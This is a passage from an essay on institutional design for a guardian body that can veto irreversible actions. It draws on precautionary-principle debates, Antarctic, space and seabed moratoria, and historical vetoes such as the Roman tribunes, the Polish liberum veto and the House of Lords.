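Most blocks would cause far fewer than 170,000 deaths a day, because the guardian is responsible only for the deaths that the blocked action would have prevented. Delaying a probe launch probably kills nobody, but delaying a medical technology might kill millions, and the guardian should count those deaths as an irreversible loss.

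### Precaution on both sides

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turned option theory into a rule for regulators, which he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should give up some money or opportunities now to keep the option of preventing it later. How much they should give up depends on the details. Permanence alone doesn't justify much precaution, because a permanent loss can be trivial, as in Sunstein's example of losing a wisdom tooth.

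For climate change, keeping options open may mean acting early, for example by investing in cleaner energy before anyone knows how bad the warming will be. Sunstein calls this approach "act, then learn," in contrast to "wait and learn." A guardian could block a polluting project, but it couldn't build wind farms or sea walls, so it couldn't keep options open when that requires more than stopping someone.

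Either choice may also cause irreversible losses. A country can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, while the gases it would otherwise have emitted can stay in the air for centuries. Fisher, whom Sunstein quotes, thought the theory alone couldn't show whether this was a reason to invest sooner or later. Sunstein thinks the losses from warming justify the spending, but he reaches that conclusion by comparing the sizes of the losses, because irreversibility doesn't favor either side.

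A guardian would face similar conflicts. Suppose scientists want to release mosquitoes carrying a genetic change that would spread by itself and wipe out the species that transmit malaria. Nobody could recall the change once it had spread through the wild population. If a review delayed the release for ten years, the deaths of children from malaria during that time would also be irreversible. A mandate to prevent every irreversible harm would therefore require the guardian both to block the release and to allow it.

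*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) makes this objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle, which call for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. Sunstein argues that such a principle, taken literally, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from harmful drugs but also keeps them from getting some that would help. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more use of coal. He also describes a proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually. Some researchers think that expensive regulation causes deaths by making people poorer, with estimates ranging from one death per $7 million to one per $50 million. At those rates, the arsenic rule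 would cause between 4 and about 29 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, but someone who wanted to avoid every possible risk would have to take them seriously.

He thinks the principle seems usable only because people look at some of the risks and overlook others. A guardian would be especially prone to this, because it would search each application for what could go wrong with the proposed action, while nobody applies for permission to delay. The guardian should therefore have to publish an estimate of what will be lost because of each block, and who will lose it, alongside its account of what people will learn.

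Defenders of precaution reply that officials are usually shortsighted, so a principle that favors caution corrects their bias. Sunstein accepts that this is sometimes true. The argument is a fairly good defense of a guardian when companies and governments are already pressing hard for speed, but only if someone other than the guardian can weigh both sides.

### When people learn what to value

Option theory usually assumes that people know what they want and are uncertain only about the facts. The long reflection would also change what people want. *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) models a society that is using up a fixed resource, such as oil, without knowing how much later generations will care about it. At some unknown date, the value of consuming the resource will rise or fall. If the possible rise and fall balance out on average,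 the best policy is to use the resource as fast as if preferences would never change. Uncertainty about future values is a reason to conserve only if people expect later generations to value the resource more on average.

This result depends on what the change in values does. In this version of the model, it makes the remaining resource more or less valuable without changing the best way to use it, so learning about it wouldn't alter anyone's plans. If the result held for other kinds of change too, it would weaken the case for the long reflection, because people would seem to need a reason to expect a particular change in their values before they wait. But when people also value the unused stock, as they might value a forest, Beltratti and colleagues find that a possible change in preferences can make it best to conserve either more or less.

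Moral learning can even turn a gain into a loss. In the earlier example, settling a region of space was worth plus half a trillion if totalism is right and minus half a trillion if a critical-level view is. If each theory is 50% likely to be right, settling now is worth zero on average. Waiting to find out which is right, and then settling only if it is totalism, is worth a quarter of a trillion on average. Reflection is very valuable here because it could reverse the decision.

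That calculation assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in both theories, but the economics doesn't show that it does. It also assumes that people's later views will be better than their current ones. If values only drift, waiting hands the decision to people with different tastes, and nobody learns anything. A guardian can ask engineers when they will finish testing a recall system, but nobody can promise a theory of population ethics by 2060 or show that one is 83% likely by then. For questions of value, the guardian could at most require evidence that people were working on the question and that their views were still changing for reasons they could explain.

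### Letting the guardian weigh costs

A guardian that ignores what is lost by waiting will sometimes do terrible harm, and politicians may not put up with it for long, as the Tellico Dam case showed. But weighing those losses would make its mandate much broader. The guardian would have to compare deaths with money and both with the loss of distant galaxies, so it could no longer be neutral about values. It could also get nearly any answer it wanted by slightly adjusting the numbers. In the worked example, raising the immediate gain from 4 to 5 changes the answer from "wait" to "act now."

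In theory, a charge on acting now could replace some of this judgment, but the guardian has no power to tax, and calculating the charge requires the same judgments about value. Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development. In the example, someone who ignored learning and had to pay 4.8 to act now would compare 0.4 from acting with 1.2 from waiting, and would correctly choose to wait.

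It would be better to divide the judgment about delay between the guardian and the people who write its mandate. The guardian would judge only whether there was something to learn, whether the answer could change the decision, and when it was likely to arrive. The mandate's writers would set a maximum delay for each class of action, perhaps twenty years for launching self-replicating probes and one year for a medical technology. They would therefore weigh the harms of delay before knowing which company or country would be asking. Harms that emerged later, such as a new epidemic, could be reasons to end a block early but never to impose or extend one. The guardian would also have to publish its reasons for ending a block early.

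Some actions don't fit this scheme. An experiment might have a 1% chance of killing everyone, with no foreseeable study that could show whether it would. The OECD is right that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, but the experiment may still be too bad a gamble to take at any time. Refusing it for that reason would be a permanent ban, which a body whose authority rests on a temporary period of reflection shouldn't issue. Within one country, the guardian could block the experiment for a fixed time while the legislature decided whether to prohibit it. Rival powers have no common legislature, so unless they could agree on a prohibition, the guardian would have to either let the experiment go ahead or refuse it indefinitely.

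## Choosing between case-by-case vetoes and agreed moratoria

Rival powers have sometimes agreed on prohibitions without a common legislature. These agreements usually freeze a whole class of actions or claims and leave the underlying dispute unsettled. A designer who relied on such moratoria could remove some, perhaps most, of the guardian's discretion.

The main advantage of a moratorium over case-by-case vetoes is timing. A guardian that judges case by case makes every decision while a particular applicant is waiting, and that applicant may have investors or an army behind it. The parties to a moratorium decide once, ideally before anyone knows who will want to break it, and afterward no official is worth bribing for consent. But a moratorium is about as hard to correct as it was to agree on. If the parties define the banned class of actions too broadly, they stop harmless projects for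 decades, and if they define it too narrowly, a dangerous project can go ahead legally.

### Claims and minerals in Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of these claims but reserved the right to make their own. These nine countries and three others signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) in December 1959. Under Article IV, a country that joins keeps any claim it has and doesn't have to recognize anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does in Antarctica can support a claim or count against it.

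The rule about activities matters as much as the ban on new claims. Without it, each country would have a reason to build bases to strengthen its title, and its rivals would have a reason to build more. A guardian's founders could copy the rule by agreeing that no settlement begun during the reflection will count toward ownership afterward. This would remove the legal reward for moving early, but a settler already using a star system would still have a large practical advantage.

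The parties check on each other. Any country with full voting rights (a "consultative party") can send observers to any station at any time, inspect ships and aircraft where they load and unload, and fly over the whole continent. Leaving the treaty is slow. Since 1991 any consultative party has been able to call a conference to review the treaty, but none has. If such a conference approves an amendment that doesn't take effect within two years, any party can withdraw with two years' notice.

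The Antarctic Treaty did not mention mining. In 1988, after six years of negotiation, the parties finished an agreement that would have permitted mining under strict regulation, but it could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim joined. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* recounts that Australia and France refused and pushed for a ban instead. The parties had asked their citizens not to prospect during the talks, so the refusal led to a stricter freeze, whereas holdouts usually threaten one.

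The result was the Madrid Protocol, which governments signed in 1991 and took effect in 1998. Article 7 bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that the ban has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. Only the procedure for changing it will be different after that year. Until then, any change needs the consent of every consultative party. Afterward, any one of them can call a review conference, which can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, according to the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 25*. The majority must include three quarters (at least 20) of the 26 countries that were consultative parties when the protocol was adopted.

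An adopted amendment takes effect only after all 26 countries agree to it, according to *The Antarctic Treaty*, a guide from ASOC, a coalition of conservation groups. CSIS's *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica* adds that nobody can remove the mining ban until binding mining rules are in force.

The United States insisted on a way out. If an amendment hasn't taken effect three years after a conference adopts it, any party can leave the protocol on two years' notice. Leaving is harder than the phrase "walkout-and-mine option" in Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024) suggests. A country that wanted to leave would first need at least 20 of the 26 to vote for an amendment, and even if a conference adopted one in 2048, nobody could leave before 2053. A country that left would still belong to the Antarctic Treaty,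 under which its mines would give it no title to the land.

The main strain on the ban comes from its exception for research. Daily Maverick (2024) reported on Russian oil and gas surveys in the region, and Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, responded that his country would firmly oppose any attempt at extraction. An observer can board a survey ship and see exactly what equipment it carries, but this may not show whether the survey is for research, because the same seismic data is useful to geologists and oil companies. The parties reaffirmed the ban in 2023, which suggests it is in no immediate danger.

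### Title without extraction in space

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. So no country can own the Moon, but lawyers disagree about whether a company can own what it digs up there. Supporters of ownership compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water. Opponents reply that carrying off the valuable part of a place appropriates it, and that Article I requires countries to use space for the benefit of all.

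Governments have started to decide by themselves whether space resources can be owned. According to *Four Alternative Scenarios of Commons in Space* (Yap, Janssen and colleagues, 2023), the United States, Japan, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws that in principle allow property claims over these resources. The paper adds that the Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement on exploring space, also broaden the scope for such claims.

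This dispute matters to a guardian because a self-replicating craft could turn an entire asteroid into copies of itself without anyone claiming ownership of it. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty froze territorial claims in 1959 and banned mining in 1991. Of the two, the Outer Space Treaty clearly bars only territorial claims. It lets countries visit one another's stations on the Moon, but it created no inspectorate, and a country can withdraw on one year's notice.

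### The seabed from 1969 to 2026

Lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie across large parts of the deep Pacific floor. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly (1969) declared that states and companies had to refrain from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until an international regime existed, and that nobody should recognize any claim there.

The UN General Assembly adopted *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. Assembly resolutions don't bind countries as treaties do, and the United States, the Soviet Union and other industrial powers voted against this one. The Assembly then passed *UNGA Resolution 2749 (XXV)* (1970) without opposition. That resolution repeated that nobody could appropriate the seabed, but its only provision on mining was that a future regime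 would govern it.

That regime is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, which created the International Seabed Authority. The Authority has more than 170 members, but the United States has never joined. The Authority has issued exploration contracts and is still negotiating the rules for commercial mining. Nobody has mined the international seabed commercially, so the slow negotiations have worked much like a moratorium. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries wanted a formal moratorium or a "precautionary pause," according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

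In March 2025 the US subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company announced that it would apply to mine under a 1980 US law instead. The next month President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that mining without the Authority's approval would violate international law. In July 2026 the United States told the Authority's members that it had not approved any applications.

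The applications have advanced since then. On September 30, conservation groups sued the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the responsible US agency, for certifying the company's exploration application, a step before a license, without publishing the documents behind it (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals, had passed an earlier stage in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). On November 9, The Metals Company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both an exploration license and a commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The freeze might therefore formally last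 only a few more weeks.

The US government has gone further in waters it controls, which the international rules don't cover. In November it awarded its first exploration leases for deep-sea mining. One company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre, as Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. Officials held the auction for areas off American Samoa after a federal judge had found that regulators broke wildlife law, according to Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026). By the end of the month a federal court had halted the administration's Pacific mining plans under the Endangered Species Act, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026). Unlike the Authority, an American court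 can order an American agency to stop.

The Authority has trouble even with its own contractors. In January 2026 it asked 21 of them to report anything that might breach their obligations, and all 21 reported nothing. Two contractors linked to The Metals Company then took the Authority to an international tribunal, which in July ordered the Authority to explain its inquiry to them. Greenpeace argued that the two had used their contracts to gather data that went into the American application. The Authority's council extended one of those contracts the same month, and several members stressed that this did not prejudge the inquiry. The members also postponed until 2027 the decision on whether to ask the tribunal if the ban on appropriation binds countries that never joined. So far, The Metals Company seems to have faced few consequences for working outside the system.

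### A scientific moratorium without a treaty

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use it to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to its use. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Nobody had detected the experiment in time to stop it, though a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

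In 2019 the biologist Eric Lander and 17 others proposed that countries pledge not to allow pregnancies from gene-edited embryos for perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted others for around two years. Governments never adopted a global pledge, but Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice and none explicitly permitted it. In the United States, the barrier is partly a budget clause that stops regulators from considering applications, and Congress has to keep renewing the clause.

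In May 2025 three organizations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Later that year Preventive, an American startup, announced that it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing. A company can avoid this moratorium by finding a country with weaker rules, without having to withdraw from any agreement.

### When freezes hold

| Freeze | Who checks | How to get out | What one breach could do |
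|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic claims | Observers from any consultative party | A conference, a stalled amendment, then two years' notice | Create no legal title |
| Antarctic mining | The same observers | Similar steps, but not before 2053 | Damage one part of the continent |
| National claims in space | Other countries, without an inspectorate | One year's notice | Settle much of the galaxy |
| Seabed mining | The Authority, largely from contractors' reports | One year's notice, or never joining | Damage one mining area |
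| Heritable embryo editing | National regulators | Move to another country | Change one family line |

The chance to profit from breaking a freeze only partly explains why some freezes are harder than others to agree and keep. The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty were agreed before anyone could profit from breaking them. But nobody could mine the seabed profitably in 1969 either, and the seabed vote that year still split the countries that hoped to mine from those that didn't. The Madrid Protocol doesn't fit this explanation well either, because its parties had taken mining seriously enough to spend six years writing rules for it before they banned it. He Jiankui broke the scientific moratorium before there was any real market for edited embryos, so profit isn't the only motive that matters.

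A better explanation is that everyone who could break a freeze needs to gain something from it. Article IV let the claimants keep their claims and both superpowers keep their options open. The 1969 resolution called on the likely miners to wait for a regime that other countries would help design, and offered them little in return. Acting early helps mainly because fewer countries know yet that they would win the race.

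The harm that holdouts do depends on the last column of the table. Suppose 20 countries and companies could each break a freeze, and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given decade. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. A seabed moratorium could survive a violation and still protect most of the ocean floor, but a single launch might be enough to defeat a moratorium on self-replicating probes. An agreement alone is therefore weakest for actions like launching probes, which is also where a guardian is most needed.

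### MacAskill's clauses and triggers for space

MacAskill wants to freeze interstellar expansion while few people care about it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests that any new space law or treaty could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Another version would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks a clause like this might pass without much pushback. He fears that without one, the rule would be "seizers keepers," in which whoever grabs a resource first holds it indefinitely.

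The Antarctic record gives this idea some support, but the seabed vote is a warning. The clause will be easy to pass only while no country expects to win the race to the stars, and the United States already takes a very permissive view of private extraction in space. "International agreement" also needs a definition. Requiring unanimity could let one country hold everyone back forever, which is Hanson's worry, but the countries able to launch may ignore a simple majority. A reasonable model is the Madrid Protocol's requirement of 20 out of 26 votes to adopt a change, without its further requirement that all 26 ratify.

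MacAskill also suggests limits that take effect only after a specified event. For example, a limit could start once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, or once an intelligence explosion has begun, a period when AI drives extremely fast progress in AI itself. A government can agree to such a limit without giving anything up right away, and it may not yet know whether the limit will hurt it or its rivals.

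People could argue about what to count toward a percentage. Industry estimates put the space economy at around $600 billion, or roughly 0.5% of world output. Nearly all of that is satellite services and equipment for people on Earth, and mining in space contributes essentially nothing. It would be even harder to agree on when an intelligence explosion had started, and the country in the lead would have a strong incentive to deny that it had.

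The trigger could also come too late. If the space economy doubled every six months while Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's to the same size in about 3.3 years. Under a treaty with the Outer Space Treaty's exit terms, a country that gave notice on the day the limits began would be free of them a year later, when the space economy was only 4% of the size of Earth's. The notice period should be much longer than the time a leading country would need to get beyond anyone's reach. Governments would have to agree to that before the trigger, while they still don't know which of them will be ahead.

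### What a guardian would still have to do

Moratoria could probably replace most of the vetoes a designer can foresee. Claims to other star systems and launches of self-replicating craft are easy to name, and few actors are capable of either. For these actions, a ban written by the parties themselves is better than a guardian's discretion because it leaves less to judge and gives nobody a reason to lobby the guardian for a favorable interpretation of "irreversible."

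Unforeseen dangers are harder to handle because a list of moratoria, like the closed lists that might define irreversibility, covers only what its drafters imagined. The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty left out mining and banned it 32 years later, which worked because nobody was ready to drill. A new technology might leave less than 32 months to act. The parties could shorten the gap by promising to meet within 90 days whenever one of them nominates a new class of action, and to refrain from that action until they have voted. The General Assembly tried roughly this in 1969, but without a promise that every party had accepted in advance.

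Exceptions would also need case-by-case judgment. If the parties ban interstellar travel except for science, someone has to decide whether a particular probe is scientific, and the dispute over Russia's surveys shows how hard that can be. The guardian could decide within limits set by the parties. But its power to refuse would then become a power to license, and an exemption would be extremely valuable to a company whose rivals had to stay. The guardian should therefore announce each exemption well before it takes effect, and every party should be able to inspect the craft, as parties to the Antarctic Treaty can inspect one another's bases.

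Neither approach does much to restrain a country that never signs. The United States hasn't joined the convention that governs the Seabed Authority, so the convention doesn't oblige it to obey the Authority, and it would have no more reason to obey a guardian it hadn't agreed to create. The veto would then depend on other countries being able to prevent the launch or willing to make it too expensive.

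## Shaping the veto: lessons from offices that could only say no

The guardian would still need a veto for actions that no moratorium covers. Rome and Poland-Lithuania both gave officials an almost unlimited power to refuse, and in both places people found ways to use it for more than refusing. These cases count against the argument that a guardian can be trusted with a veto because a body that can only refuse can't do much harm.

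### The Roman tribunes

According to tradition, Rome's plebeians, the citizens outside its hereditary aristocracy, walked out of the city in 494 BC because of their debts and refused to return until they had their own officials, the tribunes of the plebs. From 457 BC there were ten tribunes. A tribune could stop an order from a consul (one of the two annual heads of state), a decree of the senate or a vote on a new law by announcing that he forbade it. He didn't have to give a reason, but he had to be there in person, and his power ended about a mile outside the city.

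A tribune commanded no soldiers. He relied on an oath by the plebeians to defend him, which made him "sacrosanct", meaning that anyone who harmed him or ignored his veto could be put to death. This arrangement lasted more than three centuries, which is encouraging for a guardian without an army. But it depended on having an angry crowd close by, which would be impossible at a launch site on the Moon.

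Each tribune could also block the other nine. Plutarch's *Life of Tiberius Gracchus* explains that the majority could not prevail if one tribune was opposed. So anyone who wanted to stop a popular bill needed to win over only one of the ten. Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), thought the senate had let the plebeians double the number of tribunes because it expected to use some against others.

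Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), describes an early case. Two tribunes, Licinius and Sextius, proposed laws to ease debts, limit how much land one person could occupy and reserve one of the two consulships for a plebeian. The patricians persuaded other tribunes to veto the bills. Sextius answered that he would use "this same weapon," and he and Licinius began vetoing the election of Rome's senior officials. By Livy's account, the city went without these officials for five years. The two tribunes allowed elections when an allied town came under attack but kept campaigning for their laws, and in 367 BC the patricians gave in. Sextius became consul the next year.

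Modern historians doubt that the gap in elections lasted five years, and Livy was writing more than three centuries afterward. But if he is even roughly right, two men used a veto to win a debt law, a land law and a consulship. They had no objection to elections and blocked them only because everyone else needed them. Tribunes could also propose laws, which a guardian couldn't, but Licinius and Sextius had failed to get theirs passed with that power alone.

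### What happened when nobody could override a veto

In 133 BC another tribune, Tiberius Gracchus, proposed to take back public land that rich Romans were occupying illegally, compensate them, and give the land to poor citizens. The landowners persuaded his friend and fellow tribune Marcus Octavius, who held a lot of public land himself, to veto the bill. According to Plutarch, Tiberius offered to cover Octavius's loss with his own money, but Octavius refused.

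Tiberius responded to the veto by replacing his bill with a harsher one that paid the landowners nothing. He forbade all other officials to do public business until the people had voted on it, and put his own seal on the temple that housed the treasury. When the senate failed to settle the dispute, he asked the assembly to remove Octavius from office. The assembly voted by tribe, and 18 of the 35 tribes made a majority. After 17 had voted, Tiberius stopped the count, embraced Octavius and begged him to give way. Octavius looked across at the landowners and told Tiberius to do what he pleased. The next tribe's vote removed Octavius. One of Tiberius's freedmen dragged him off the platform, and in the riot that followed someone tore out the eyes of a servant who was shielding Octavius.

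The land law then passed, but an opponent named Titus Annius asked Tiberius whether he would remove another tribune too, if Annius appealed to that tribune for protection against him and this made him angry. Tiberius, normally a ready speaker, said nothing. He later saw that the removal had upset ordinary people as well as nobles, and he defended it in a long speech. He argued that a tribune is sacrosanct because he serves the people, so a tribune who robs them of their vote has already given up his office. Later that year a crowd of senators and their followers beat Tiberius to death.

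Annius and Tiberius were both right. If the public can dismiss someone for using a veto, the veto protects only what is already popular, but if it can't, one man with a financial interest can stop everything. Rome had no procedure for setting aside a single veto while leaving its holder in office, so the argument about a land bill turned into one about whether tribunes were safe at all. A guardian's founders could avoid this by letting another body override a block and by allowing removal only for misconduct such as taking bribes. They should also disqualify anyone with a financial interest in a case, as Octavius had, from ruling on it.

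### From tribunes to emperors

A century later the tribunes' powers passed to the emperors. In 23 BC Augustus, who had won control of Rome in a civil war, took the powers of a tribune without the office, which he couldn't hold because he was a patrician. The plebeians had made their tribunes untouchable because tribunes were weak, and this protection now covered the most powerful man in Rome. Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History, 53.17* that the powers let an emperor cancel the acts of any other official and destroy, without a trial, anyone who seemed to have wronged him even slightly, including in words.

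Tacitus, in *The Annals* (translated 2017), says Augustus wanted a title that would mark him as pre-eminent without calling him king or dictator. Emperors dated their reigns by the title and gave it to the men they wanted to succeed them.

But Augustus had the army and would have ruled Rome without a veto. Dio lists the veto alongside the powers to raise troops, collect money and declare war. It gave Augustus a respectable title and a lawful way to stop any official who opposed him. According to *Summi fastigii vocabulum*, an article on the title's history, he took the power so quietly that the exact date of the law is unknown, and ordinary Romans were so unimpressed that they spent the next five years trying to re-elect him consul.

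A guardian with only a veto is therefore unlikely to become a ruler like Augustus. The greater danger is that someone who already controls an army or a government will acquire the veto. The mandate should forbid the guardian's members to hold any other office. Iran's Guardian Council, which both reviews laws and vets election candidates, is a warning about combining powers. The mandate should also forbid anyone who isn't a member to hold the veto, since Augustus held the tribunes' veto without being a tribune.

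Rousseau drew on this history in his chapter on what he called the tribunate, a body outside both the legislature and the executive that keeps the balance between them. He thought its lack of other powers made it stronger, because "while it can do nothing, it can prevent anything from being done." He warned that a tribunate with even slightly too much strength overturns the whole state, and that it becomes a tyranny when it takes over the executive work it was supposed to restrain. His examples were the Roman tribunes; the ephors of Sparta, who killed one of their kings; and Venice's Council of Ten, which he called a tribunal of blood.

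Rousseau proposed that the law set periods when the tribunate would not exist, which a special commission could cut short in an emergency. He reasoned that officials who take up a revived office start with the power the law gives them, not with whatever their predecessors had added. He admitted that no government had tried this.

Gaps would be dangerous in a guardian's case, because if it were dormant for one year in every ten, anyone planning a forbidden launch would schedule it for that year. But Rousseau's reason for wanting gaps is a good one, and designers could act on it while keeping the guardian active. New members could take over on a fixed date with no duty to follow their predecessors' interpretations of the mandate, while existing blocks stayed in force until their own deadlines.

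### One deputy against a parliament

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth gave a cruder veto to many more people. Its nobles regarded one another as equals, so their parliament, the Sejm, was supposed to decide everything unanimously. Under the *liberum veto* ("free veto"), any deputy could call out "I do not allow it," which ended the session and voided every law it had already passed.

Historians usually credit the first use of the liberum veto to Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Upytė in Lithuania. In 1652, during a Cossack uprising, he refused to let the Sejm sit beyond its normal term. Some historians have suspected that he was acting for Janusz Radziwiłł, a powerful magnate, but nobody has found evidence of it. The other deputies could have ignored him, but they accepted his objection as valid, and later deputies went further. In 1669 one broke up a session before its term ended, and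 in 1688 another did so before the Sejm had elected its speaker.

By historians' counts, the Sejm met about 150 times between 1573 and 1763, and about a third of those sessions passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. The problem grew worse over time, and under King Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any legislation.

Foreign powers, chiefly Russia and Prussia, bribed deputies to paralyze the Sejm, and magnates did the same through deputies who depended on them. It is often hard to prove who was behind a particular veto, as with Siciński's, partly because deputies didn't have to explain themselves. The foreign interest in keeping the rule is much better documented. Russia and Prussia agreed in 1764 to preserve the Commonwealth's constitution, including the veto. In 1768, under Russian pressure, the Sejm made the veto on major matters of state an unalterable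 law, with Catherine the Great as guarantor.

Nobles could lawfully get around the veto by forming a confederation, a league for some declared purpose, because a Sejm that met under one decided by majority. The Sejm that opened in 1788 met this way, and on May 3, 1791 it adopted a constitution that abolished the liberum veto. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

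Many historians consider the veto a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline. Others see it more as a symptom, arguing that the great magnates were already too strong for the king, that the wars of the mid-17th century had ruined much of the country, and that nobles who wanted a stronger state could have used confederations sooner. The timing gives this view some support, because the Sejm had worked by consensus for generations before anyone used the principle to wreck a session. But if the veto made little difference, it is hard to explain why Russia and Prussia protected it. It seems most likely that other things weakened the Commonwealth and the veto then stopped it from recovering.

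Poland's liberum veto was nearly impossible to repeal, because in an ordinary session a single deputy could veto the repeal. A guardian could cause the same kind of lock-in, so it should never be able to veto changes to its own mandate. Each block should also stop only the action it names. A Polish deputy who wanted to stop one tax had to strike down every law of the session, which gave supporters of the other laws a strong reason to meet his demands.

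### Vetoes that only delay

The tribunes and the Polish deputies had absolute vetoes, which stand until the holder withdraws them. A suspensive veto only delays.

Britain's House of Lords has had both an absolute veto and a power only to delay. It could once reject any bill outright. After it rejected the government's budget in 1909, ministers threatened to have the king create enough new lords to outvote the opposition, and the Lords accepted the Parliament Act of 1911. From then on, they could delay a tax or spending bill for a month and most other bills for about two years, after which the elected House of Commons could pass them alone. A second Act, in 1949, reduced the two years to about one.

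Between 1911 and 2004, only seven bills became law without the Lords' consent. Governments evidently preferred amending a bill to waiting for it, so even the power to delay a bill by a year gives the Lords some influence.

The 1911 Act left the Lords an absolute veto only over bills that would extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. Such a bill would let members of the Commons postpone their own election. This veto resembles a guardian's quite closely, because it protects the elections that voters can use to punish nearly any other abuse.

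The Parliament Act 1949 is a less comforting precedent. It was one of the seven Acts passed without the Lords' consent, and the Commons used it to shorten the time the Lords could delay a bill. A guardian with a suspensive veto could lose it in the same way unless changing the veto required a much larger majority than overriding a single block.

Delay also protects much less when the action is irreversible. If the Commons waits a year and passes a bad law anyway, a later parliament can repeal it. Nobody can recall a self-replicating probe after launch, so a year's delay helps only if people use that time, for example to agree on a prohibition.

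Israel's Commission for Future Generations had a weaker power still. The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016) sets out the law that created it in 2001 as part of the Israeli parliament. The commissioner, former judge Shlomo Shoham, could examine any bill or regulation with significant consequences for future generations, in fields from natural resources to education. He could demand documents from ministries and state companies, although a minister could withhold them if disclosure might endanger security, foreign relations or public safety. A summary of his opinion went to the full parliament with the bill. He had no vote, but he could delay bills because the law required committee chairs to allow him "reasonable time – at his discretion" to prepare that opinion.

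NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)* reports that the World Future Council, an advocacy group, argued that the Knesset Commission for Future Generations had an informal veto over lawmaking. If so, Shoham, the commissioner, was wary of using it. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him as saying that a commissioner who delayed a bill risked "antagonism from all sides," so he did it rarely and behind the scenes.

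The Knesset found even this too much and ended the Commission in 2006, after a single term. Members complained about its cost and its interference in their work. One said it had failed to separate supplying facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad." A guardian that judged only whether people could undo an action would have a better answer to that complaint than Shoham, whose job was much broader.

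Hungary's experience was similar. It created a commissioner with comparable powers in 2007 and demoted the post in 2011, according to Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (2026). Wales gave its Future Generations Commissioner the softer powers of reviewing public bodies and making recommendations, and any body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons. In 2019 the Welsh government abandoned a £1.4 billion motorway extension that the commissioner had opposed, and the first minister said the law that established the commissioner's office had been instrumental. But someone who worked closely with the office told Averchenkova and colleagues that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening."

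Three offices are too few to prove much, but two of them lost their powers within about five years, which counts against Rousseau's belief that a body of this kind is never too weak. The three cases also suggest that legislators may resent a delaying power even when its holder barely uses it. The Welsh model avoids that resentment by leaving the decision with the people the office is meant to restrain. That is tolerable for decisions about motorways, but it would not stop someone determined to launch a probe.

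### How a block becomes a bargain

Shoham's procedure allowed for bargaining. According to a flow chart in the Knesset paper, a bill could go forward without his opinion if its sponsors had agreed on changes with him beforehand. This gave sponsors in a hurry a reason to accept his changes, even though he had no power to write laws.

Suppose a project is worth 100 to its backers, and blocking it costs the holder of the veto nothing. If the veto can block the project permanently, the holder can demand up to 100 to let it proceed. How much the holder gets depends on patience and skill, and an even split would be 50. If the veto only delays the project, and the delay costs the backers 8, the holder can demand at most 8, because the backers would rather wait than pay more.

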